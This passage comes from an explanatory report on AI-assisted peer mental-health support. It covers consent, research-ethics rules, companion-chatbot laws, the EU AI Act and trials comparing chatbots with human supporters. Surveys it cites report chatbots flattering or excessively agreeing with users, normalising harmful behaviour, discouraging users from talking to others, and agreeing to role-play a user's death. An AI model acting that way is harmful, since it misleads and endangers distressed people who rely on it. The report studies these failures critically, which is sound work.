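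Within days of the report, Crisis Text Line ended the sharing and said it had asked Loris to delete the data. A researcher on Crisis Text Line's board, danah boyd, said publicly that sharing the data had been wrong. Deleting the data would not by itself change any software Loris had already trained on it.

Crisis Text Line continued some secondary use of its conversations. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, used them to study how volunteers improve. This research is easier to defend because better counselling is close to what texters came for. But it is still a different use from answering the texter, and a platform should explain it in plain words outside the terms of service.

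### When American research rules apply

The main American rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, apply only if a project meets three conditions:

1. It is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge.
2. It involves human subjects, meaning living people whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use.
3. It has a link to the federal government. The scope clause in the Social Security Administration's *To what does this policy apply?* covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates.

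Federal rules require an institutional review board (IRB) to review federally funded research with people unless an exemption applies. The rules cover a university trial with a federal grant, but usually not a company testing a feature with its own money. However, many universities review all their research with people, whoever pays for it, and Maryland law extends the federal rules to research without federal money.

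Anonymised data often falls outside the rules, even at a university. According to the legal reference site Health Information & the Law, the rules cover private information only if someone could identify the person from it. Stony Brook University relied on this point in its ruling on Koko's crisis-resource experiment. The rules therefore do little to protect a seeker whose conversation a platform anonymises and passes on.

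Morris's claim that the GPT-3 test would have been exempt at a university is doubtful. The exemption that seems closest covers brief, harmless behavioural experiments, but only with adults who agree beforehand. Koko's users were mostly adolescents, and Koko had not asked for their agreement.

Koko could instead have asked an IRB to waive consent. An IRB can do this if, among other conditions, the study poses no more than minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. Minimal risk means that the potential harm is no more likely or severe than what people encounter in daily life or routine examinations. Koko could have compared the study's risks to those of its ordinary service, but someone with no stake in the product should have judged that argument.

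#### The case for review anyway

A bad reply hurts a seeker just as much whether a company or the government pays for the test. An outside reviewer would also ask practical questions that a team excited about a new feature might skip, such as who catches a dangerous draft, what happens to users under 18, and what result would stop the test early.

One argument against requiring institutional review board (IRB) review for every comparison is that platforms constantly reword prompts, reorder posts and adjust moderation, and any of these changes could affect someone in distress. Faced with such a requirement, a small charity might stop running comparisons and release changes to everyone. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, uses the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to object to an experiment comparing two policies when people would accept either policy if it applied to everyone. Koko might have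 faced less criticism if it had given drafts to all its volunteers and measured nothing, though this would have exposed more people seeking support to the drafts without producing any findings.

This is a good argument against using measurement as the trigger for review, but a poor one against reviewing AI drafts, which change who composes the words that a distressed person reads. A better trigger would be the risk of the change, whether or not the platform plans to study it. Moving a button wouldn't need outside review, but introducing AI-written replies or sending posts to a new company would. One approval could cover later adjustments within agreed limits, such as rewording an instruction to the model.

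### Four ways to tell the seeker

A platform could handle the same AI-assisted reply in at least four ways:

| Notice | What the seeker learns | When | What refusing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Never, unless it comes out later | There is nothing to refuse |
| Clause in the terms of service | That the service may use AI, if they read it | At sign-up, perhaps months earlier | The whole service |
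| Label on the message | That AI helped with this reply | After a model has processed their post | This reply, and a wait for another |
| Choice before matching | How volunteers may use AI, and what the alternative is | Before a model or a volunteer reads the post | Little, if an unassisted reply comes about as fast |

A clause in the terms of service may protect the platform legally, but most people seeking support learn nothing from it. A label is much better because it is specific and arrives with the message, but it comes too late to count as consent, as in Koko's test.

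Only a choice offered before matching lets the seeker decide before AI is used. The platform could ask briefly: "A volunteer will answer you and may use AI to help write the reply. AI would read your post. Is that all right, or would you like a reply written without AI?" It can ask about using the conversation to train AI afterward, when the person may be calmer, and treat no answer as a refusal.

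This choice is fair only if people who refuse AI drafts don't have to wait much longer for a reply. Suppose 70% of a platform's volunteers use drafts, and the platform sends posts from people who refuse them only to the other 30%. If all volunteers are equally active, the wait for those posts could be several times longer. The platform could avoid most of this delay by switching the tool off for those posts, so that any volunteer could answer them. Some volunteers who depend on drafts would skip them, so the platform should still compare waiting times.

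Some people might leave when asked for consent, as Morris feared in the crisis-resource experiment, so a platform should check how many do. A crisis line could connect the person first and keep AI off until they agree.

Asking first also makes honest research possible. A platform could explain a study to people who are happy with either kind of reply, invite them to join, and randomly assign those who agree to supporters with or without the tool. The results would not apply to people who refused AI, but nobody would receive an experimental message without knowing about the study.

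### Whether heavy editing makes disclosure unnecessary

If a volunteer rewrites nearly all of an AI draft, a label might give the wrong impression. People don't disclose that they used a spellchecker or asked a friend how to word something. The label penalty could also make an honest, careful message feel colder than it should. On this view, the supporter has become the author, and the platform should present the message as hers.

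The argument is sound for small corrections but weaker for drafts, because the amount of editing doesn't show who decided what to say. A volunteer could change every word of "You should tell your wife tonight" and keep the advice, which came from the model. Another could leave most of a draft alone but delete "I've been there too" because it is false, and that might be the most important edit. If a platform waived the label whenever more than, say, 60% of the text had been changed, it would treat the first message as human and the second as AI-assisted.

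Editing an AI draft also doesn't protect the seeker's data, because the model has already processed his post even if the volunteer deletes the whole draft. Heavy editing can justify a milder label, or no label if the AI only corrected spelling, but it can't replace telling the seeker beforehand that AI may process what he writes.

### Illinois's act on AI in therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in 2025, is one of the strictest American laws on AI in mental health care. It bans anyone but licensed professionals from providing therapy, including through AI, with a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. But it exempts peer support, so it does not stop peer supporters from sending AI-drafted messages or require them to disclose that they used AI.

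The exemption is narrow because the act defines peer support as encouragement, understanding and guidance from people with "lived experience of mental health conditions or recovery from substance use", without clinical intervention. A volunteer who once lost a job shares that experience with the man on the forum, but losing a job isn't a mental health condition. Many crisis line volunteers may not qualify either. Whether or not they use AI, volunteers who don't qualify would have to argue that they are not providing therapy, which the act defines broadly enough to include services to "improve" someone's mental health.

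Licensed professionals face tighter limits than peers. They may use AI for administrative tasks and for supplementary ones such as keeping records, but not for therapeutic communication, which includes offering reassurance or empathy in response to distress. On a plain reading, a licensed counsellor in Illinois could not use HAILEY to improve an empathic message to a client, even if she checked every word, while an untrained peer with lived experience could. The act protects the title and practice of therapy but leaves AI-assisted messages from peers unregulated, although peers are likely to know less than licensed professionals when they check them.

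The act's definition of consent is still a useful standard for platforms. Consent has to be explicit, specific, informed and revocable, and accepting general terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters doesn't count. The act requires this consent when a professional uses AI with recorded or transcribed therapy sessions, so peer platforms would have to adopt the standard voluntarily.

### Companion chatbot laws

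Several states now regulate companion chatbots, AI systems that people talk to for company or emotional support. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a clear notice that such a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person interacting with it would be misled into thinking it was. The bill covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs.

The law doesn't fit a drafting tool for supporters well, because the user is the supporter, who knows the tool is AI and isn't using it for company. The seeker may be misled about who wrote the words, but is talking to a human. The law would probably apply if the platform sent drafts automatically, but it does not address a volunteer who sends every draft unread.

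The legal gap between companion chatbots and drafting tools affects safety as well as disclosure. California requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, including referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. This requirement probably doesn't apply to a tool that only drafts text for a human. PeerPen, for example, leaves out hotlines by default, which would likely conflict with California's rules if a one-on-one chatbot did it.

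More recent laws mostly keep the same focus. California replaced its rules on minors in September 2026 but kept its definition of a companion chatbot, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that Washington's definition resembles California's. The Washington and Oregon laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes the systems they cover as ones that simulate a sustained, human-like relationship, which a tool for editing a volunteer's reply does not do.

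New York may be the exception. Its first companion law, in force since November 2025, also concerns simulated relationships, but a law on minors that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 uses a wider definition. *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, in The Indian Express, quotes it as covering generative AI that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". That definition could cover a tool used by a 16-year-old supporter.

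If no exemption applies, New York's law might restrict practice with simulated seekers more than drafting. It prohibits outputs to minors that suggest the chatbot is human or can feel human emotions, but a simulated seeker has to act like a distressed person to be useful. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined. Services with teenage volunteers should check whether the law covers them before it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

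### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required certain disclosures about AI since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) deal almost directly with assisted messages. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

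Organisations that develop AI systems and put them into use under their own name (providers) must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with AI. This duty does not cover customer service staff who use AI to help them communicate, because the customer is dealing with a person. A service that mixes AI and human replies must disclose the AI-generated ones unless humans have "properly reviewed and sent" them as the main participants in the conversation. An AI-drafted message that a volunteer has checked and sent needs no notice under this rule.

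The word "properly" matters because the guidelines warn against using the mere possibility of human review to avoid disclosure. Review by a tired volunteer who only glances at twenty drafts before sending them might not be enough. The guidelines don't set a minimum standard for reviewing private messages. For published text, they don't count superficial checks, and they expect reviewers to have relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Many peer supporters would not meet that standard, but it belongs to a different part of Article 50, and it is unclear whether regulators would apply it to private messages. A platform that relies on human review should at least record how long drafts stay open and how often volunteers change or reject them.

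If review is inadequate, a clause in the terms of service won't meet the duty to disclose. Users must receive a clear notice no later than the first interaction, and the guidelines say reminders are likely to be necessary where users may express emotional distress. The guidelines also reject ambiguous signals, such as calling the system an "assistant". Koko's phrase "written in collaboration with Koko Bot" might not satisfy the rule today, if the rule applied to it.

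Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output in a form that software can detect, even when a volunteer reviews the draft carefully. Correcting grammar or lightly polishing the style is exempt, but rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning is not. HAILEY's change from "Don't worry!" to "It must be a real struggle!" would probably count as new content. The mark does not have to be visible in the message, so a seeker would have to suspect AI and run a detection tool to find it.

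The rule on labelling AI-written text is unlikely to apply to peer support messages. It covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which excludes private correspondence. It probably also excludes a public forum reply about one man's job loss, because the reply is meant to comfort him. The rule does not apply to volunteers who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, although someone acting under an organisation's authority may be subject to the organisation's duties.

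Calling a feature a test would not remove these duties. The act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes testing before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A company that tried a one-on-one chatbot on European seekers would normally have to tell them they were talking to AI, but not if volunteers properly reviewed and sent the same words.

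## Assisted peers compared with one-on-one chatbots

No published study appears to have compared how people seeking support fared with assisted peer supporters, unassisted ones and a chatbot. Researchers have tested chatbots against waiting lists and peer support against usual care, and have compared the text of AI-assisted and unassisted replies, so any comparison of the three is indirect. Chatbots have fairly good short-term results for depression and answer at any hour. Contact with a person has done better in the few experiments on loneliness. Assisted peers might offer some of both advantages, but nobody has tested this.

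### Effects on symptoms

The best-known chatbot trial tested Therabot, which a Dartmouth College team trained on therapy dialogues. The dialogues drew on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned each person to Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot users received daily prompts to chat for four weeks, then kept access for another four weeks without prompts.

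Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group at four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average falls among users of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about eating. These percentages overstate Therabot's effect because they include any improvement that would have happened without it. The waiting-list group also had nothing to do, so the trial can't separate the effect of the therapy from that of daily attention. Heinz and colleagues want future trials to include an active comparison group.

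Therabot users got far more contact than most people get from peer support. About 95% of those offered the chatbot used it, and they averaged 260 messages and just over six hours of use. A seeker on a forum may get a single reply of 26 words, the typical length in the HAILEY trial, and few platforms could give every seeker six hours of a volunteer's time.

Therabot also had human supervision. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice. The researchers warn that generative AI can become dangerous in a crisis if clinicians aren't overseeing it. The trial is therefore evidence for a supervised chatbot, while most people who confide in ChatGPT do so without supervision.

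Some newer trials are closer to ordinary use. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Depression fell more in both chatbot groups than in the questionnaire group, but the therapy chatbot did not do significantly better than ChatGPT, and the trial found no significant effects on anxiety or well-being. It was a small pilot, so it could have missed real differences. Still, if a general chatbot helps about as much as a specialised one, peer support platforms already compete with general chatbots that many people seeking support have on their phones.

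Menzel and Schimpf (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, tested a single chatbot session, which is closer in length to an exchange with a volunteer. They randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup either to a session on seeing the breakup differently or to surveys alone. After a week, distress had fallen more in the chatbot group, by 0.70 standard deviations among people who completed the study. A smaller advantage seemed to remain after a month. But the survey group had nobody to talk to, so a conversation with a kind stranger might have worked as well.

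The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports more modest results than the individual trials. The table compares its results with those from Croke and colleagues' review of organised digital peer support. Effects are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms than in the comparison group.

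| | Organised peer support | CBT chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | −0.28 (−0.42 to −0.14) | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) |
| Anxiety | −0.47 | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |

The intervals for depression overlap so much that neither form of help is clearly better. Peer support looks much better for anxiety, but the two sets of trials recruited different people and used different comparison groups. Professionals also took part in about half of the peer programmes, so a reply from an untrained forum member would probably help less. HAILEY's improvement in expressed empathy doesn't supply the figure missing from the table, because nobody knows how much a warmer reply reduces symptoms.

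### Loneliness

Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) ran the closest thing to a direct comparison between a peer and a chatbot. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with an AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups.

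In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) explain that they designed the chatbot to give consistent support based on relationship research. The students had no such preparation and still did better.

However, the two students were newcomers in the same position, and each might have been making a friend on campus. Neither was a peer supporter answering someone in distress. An anonymous volunteer who sends a single reply offers much less chance of friendship. The result is therefore better evidence for peer support that continues over days or weeks than for single replies, and it doesn't show much about what would happen if one student had used AI to write.

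*Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting* (Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues, 2026), so far presented only as a conference poster, also reports that human conversation reduced loneliness in a randomised study of 297 people. The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that chatbot conversations lack "that sense of being known by another person". If he is right, the value of assisted peer support depends on whether a seeker still feels known when a volunteer has read the post but AI has written most of the answer.

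Evidence that chatbots make people lonelier is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Discussing personal topics slightly increased loneliness but tended to lead to less dependence on the chatbot than open-ended conversation did. Heavier users were lonelier and socialised less, but the researchers did not control how much people used the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

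### How chatbots respond in a crisis

In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the distressed person's messages and revised a checklist of criteria for a good response in each conversation. Three AI judges scored the replies. The median model met 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%. Models rarely wrote anything harmful, but the median model met only 46% of the criteria for calming a crisis.

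The study attracted attention for a different figure. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, relaying a report in TIME, states that in about 35% of conversations the models recognised distress but offered no useful resources. That isn't quite what Rein and colleagues found. In 35.3% of the crises that a model recognised, it missed at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service. When the researchers examined 200 of these cases, 94.5% still contained some route to human help. The remaining 5.5% correspond to roughly 2% of recognised crises:

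$$0.353 \times 0.055 \approx 0.019$$

This is much better than the headline suggests, although 2% would still be a lot of people on a service with millions of users. Some of the routes appeared early in a conversation but not in the final reply.

Models seem to do worse when danger is less obvious. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that current chatbots almost never explicitly encourage suicide. But they often agreed to write fiction or play a role involving the user's own death. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports similar trouble with subtle signals in a test by Mpathic, whose customers include leading AI companies. The quality of advice also tended to decline as conversations went on.

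None of these tests shows that a volunteer would do better. The example answers that clinicians wrote met 98.7% of the DistressBench criteria, but the clinicians could see the checklist. Researchers could at least score assisted peers and chatbots on the same scale by giving volunteers the same conversations, with and without AI help. PeerPen would probably lose points because it is instructed to leave out hotlines, unless the volunteer added one.

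Chatbots also lack the accountability of a human therapist. Zainab Iftikhar, who led a Brown University study of ethical failures in AI counselling, said in a news release quoted in HealthDay's *AI Therapist?* (2026) that therapists answer to governing boards and can face malpractice claims, while no established rules cover AI counsellors. This is a strong argument for therapists, but volunteers don't answer to a licensing board either, so a peer platform needs its own supervision before it can claim this advantage over a chatbot.

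Offering a referral may matter less than the tests imply. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 89% had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis help, but this had no detectable association with contacting a professional. Suggestions to turn to a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.0). The suggestions may not have caused the contact, because people who already had someone to turn to may have mentioned that person to the chatbot, prompting the suggestion.

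Even so, a chatbot could lead people to peer support. Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line said in the TIME report that people had already contacted the service after learning about it from chatbots. She added that it is still unclear how chatbots should hand people over responsibly.

### What a human reviewer adds

A peer supporter may not improve a reply that AI could have written alone. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) reports that readers found AI replies more compassionate than even those of trained crisis responders. These readers were judging answers to other people's problems, and labeling the replies as AI-written would reduce their advantage with people seeking support. But if the AI's wording is better, a volunteer who changes it might make it worse.

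*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

One of the studies they discuss used the same design for different tasks, with these results:

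| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who knew birds better than the AI could tell when to trust it and when to overrule it. People who were poor at spotting fake reviews were probably also poor at judging when the AI was wrong, so they overruled it when it was right. The same pattern held across the experiments: people working with AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

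HAILEY's results fit this pattern, since its model working alone scored higher for empathy than supporters did with its help.

The volunteer offers more than warmth. She can catch a false claim of shared experience, and she may know that people on this forum hate a certain phrase or remember what the seeker posted last week. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving each partner the part of a task it does better. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 standard deviations could easily be due to chance. In peer support, the volunteer might decide what to say and supply any personal experience, and the AI then help with wording.

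The type of task may also matter. Combinations fell behind when people chose between fixed options, but came out slightly ahead, by a margin that could be chance, when people created something open-ended. Writing a reply with suggestions is creative work, while approving or rejecting a finished draft is much more like choosing between options. This is another reason to prefer suggested edits to whole drafts, though it is an extrapolation, since the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly did not involve writing. Current models are also much stronger than the ones tested, which probably makes it harder for a volunteer to improve the wording.

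Vaccaro and colleagues accept that outperforming unassisted people can be the right goal for AI assistance when full automation is ruled out for ethical, legal or safety reasons. Similar reasoning applies to seekers who want to hear from a person, because a reply that AI wrote and sent alone doesn't give them that, even if raters prefer its wording.

### How review becomes a formality

People often follow AI suggestions without looking for more information, which Vaccaro and colleagues call overreliance. People are more tempted to do this when the AI's drafts are better, because careful reading then rarely turns up a mistake.

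The Therabot trial gives a rough idea of how rarely it might. If about half of the 210 participants had the chatbot, its users sent about 26,000 messages in all. Staff made 13 corrections, or one for every 2,000 or so replies. A volunteer who answered ten posts a week with drafts of that quality would see one such error about every four years. If she spent two minutes checking each draft, she would spend about 67 hours on checks for every error:

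$$2{,}000 \times 2 \text{ minutes} \approx 67 \text{ hours}$$

The volunteer can see the people who are waiting. After a few hundred good AI drafts, most volunteers would probably start to skim, and they would get no warning that they had become less careful.

The harm from skimming drafts is visible only across the whole platform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform's AI drafts 10,000 replies a week and five are dangerous. Volunteers catch 80% of the dangerous drafts when they read carefully and 20% when they skim. Skimming then raises the number that reach seekers from one a week to four, while the platform would still describe every message as "reviewed by a human".

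The real error rate could be well above one in 2,000. Therabot's staff may have missed some bad replies, and drafts for people in crisis would presumably contain errors more often. Milder faults, such as giving advice too soon, would be much more common than replies bad enough for staff to correct. More frequent errors would give volunteers more reason to stay alert, but volunteers could also miss more of them.

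Existing studies show how often supporters copy suggestions, but not how often they approve bad ones. Supporters may leave a suggestion unchanged because it is good. A platform could measure over-reliance by occasionally planting a bad draft, blocking it from being sent and telling the volunteer afterwards. This would also give volunteers a reason to keep checking drafts.

### Capacity and waiting

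The best practical argument for drafts is that they might help volunteers answer more posts. The size of the benefit depends on how much of their time volunteers spend writing.

Suppose a forum receives 150 posts a day and has 20 volunteers who each give an hour every evening, or 1,200 minutes in total. A volunteer takes four minutes to read and think about each post, and six to write a reply. These numbers are invented.

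| Arrangement | Minutes per reply | Replies per evening | Posts left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers write alone | 4 + 6 = 10 | 120 | 30 |
| AI halves the writing time | 4 + 3 = 7 | 171 | 0 |
| AI halves the writing time, with a two-minute check | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 133 | 17 |
| Volunteers skim the post and the draft | 2 | 600 | 0 |
| One-on-one chatbot | 0 | No practical limit | 0 |

Halving the writing time raises capacity by only 43%, because reading and thinking take as long as before. That is still like recruiting almost nine more volunteers, enough to clear the queue. But a careful check uses up two of the three minutes saved, and the forum falls behind again. Skimming would let the forum keep up, but it removes most of what the volunteer contributes.

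A platform that promises both careful review and much shorter waits should therefore show how it saves time. Koko did not do this when it reported faster responses. Drafts could also help in a way the example leaves out, by getting replies from people who would otherwise only have read the post.

AI drafts help peer supporters write faster, but they don't shorten the wait for someone who posts when no supporter is online. If the volunteers log on at 8 p.m., a person who writes at 3 a.m. waits 17 hours. A chatbot answers within seconds and can talk to thousands of people at once, which matters where professional help is scarce. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, says the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

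#### A chatbot in the queue

Whakarongorau, the New Zealand organisation that runs the 1737 counselling service, plans to use an AI tool to talk to people while they queue for its chat services, according to the Otago Daily Times. The tool will gather information for the counsellor and give empathetic responses, but leave clinical support to people. Anna Campbell, who oversees support services there, said the number of people making contact had nearly doubled over the last few years. People will learn straight away that they are talking to AI, and can choose to wait in silence instead.

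This arrangement avoids the doubt about authorship that drafts create, because people talk to the AI and the counsellor at different times. It also gives people a real choice before they start, which Koko's label did not. Someone who refuses and waits in silence may have to explain everything again from the beginning, but they still reach the same counsellor.

The service employs counsellors, but a peer platform could copy the idea. Some of the supporters in Singapore suggested something similar for people in mild distress. The main danger is that someone may tell the AI about a suicide plan before reaching a human. The AI would need to detect the risk and move that person to the front of the queue, and the tests of subtle warning signs suggest it would sometimes fail.

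### What helpers gain

Some volunteers benefit from doing the support work that chatbots can take over. In *Helping Others Regulate Emotion Predicts Increased Regulation of One's Own Emotions and Decreased Symptoms of Depression* (2017), Doré, Morris and colleagues studied Panoply, a forerunner of Koko on which people described stressful situations and helped one another see them differently, a skill known as reappraisal. People who helped others more had larger falls in depression, seemingly partly because they used reappraisal more in their own lives.

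The researchers did not randomly assign people to help more or less, so those already recovering may have had more energy to help. It is still plausible that helping others aids recovery, because finding a kinder way to look at a stranger's problem is good practice for doing the same with one's own.

If practice is what helps, the form of AI assistance makes a big difference. An AI that drafts the whole reply does the reappraisal for the volunteer, while one that comments on a reply she has already written leaves that work to her. On services such as Koko's, where the same people seek and give support, a chatbot that answered every post would remove the benefit of helping. A trial of assisted peer support should therefore measure outcomes for volunteers as well as seekers.

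Crisis Text Line's 2026 volunteer survey also suggests that helpers benefit, but it relies on self-reports. Volunteers who enjoy the work are more likely to stay and answer a survey, so it may miss those who burned out. Some of the supporters Sim and Choo interviewed had burned out, which shows that helping can also harm the helper.

### Why some people prefer a machine

Many people use chatbots to avoid the contact that peer support offers. Varadarajan and colleagues asked their 202 participants why they had turned to AI instead of a person. The most common reason, chosen by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry someone, which a faster reply from a volunteer would not change. Only 29% said that professional help was not available soon enough, and 71% were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

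One in five survey respondents feared what might happen if they confided in a professional. One participant, who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, worried that nobody would watch him if she went into hospital. For someone in her position, a volunteer who has to report a suicide risk may be as frightening as a doctor. The survey included only people who had used AI for support, so it can't show how many people seeking support overall would choose AI over a person.

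Seekers might feel like less of a burden to an anonymous volunteer than to a friend or relative, because the volunteer has chosen to help and the seeker will never have to meet them. Seekers who also help others may feel that they are giving something back. The survey did not ask about volunteers separately, so this needs testing.

A chatbot spares the seeker another person's judgement, but the company that runs it still receives the conversation. Assisted peer support is the least private arrangement unless the model runs on the platform's own machines, because a stranger reads what the seeker wrote and an AI system also processes it.

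Varadarajan and colleagues' participants rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations highest of seven qualities, at 4.46 out of 5, and emotional warmth lowest, at 3.99. All seven scored well, so the gap is modest, but it is a useful warning for tools that train mainly on empathy scores. Nearly three-quarters of participants had encountered flattery or excessive agreement from a chatbot, and reported outcomes were worse among those who had encountered it more often. A volunteer may be more willing to disagree, unless she relies on drafts from a model that also flatters or agrees too much.

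Most participants liked their conversations with AI, and 75% often or very often found them helpful or relieving. But 54% had seen a chatbot do something potentially harmful: normalise harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to others or reinforce an unfounded belief. The figure was 67% among people who had had active suicidal thoughts in the past year and 44% among those who hadn't. People who had thought about suicide reported about as much benefit as the others but more harm and more reliance on the chatbot.

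The chatbots may not have caused this difference, since people in greater danger probably raise subjects that models handle badly. The difference is still a good reason for any service that offers a chatbot to let users reach a person from within the chat, and to tell them beforehand what that person would have to report.
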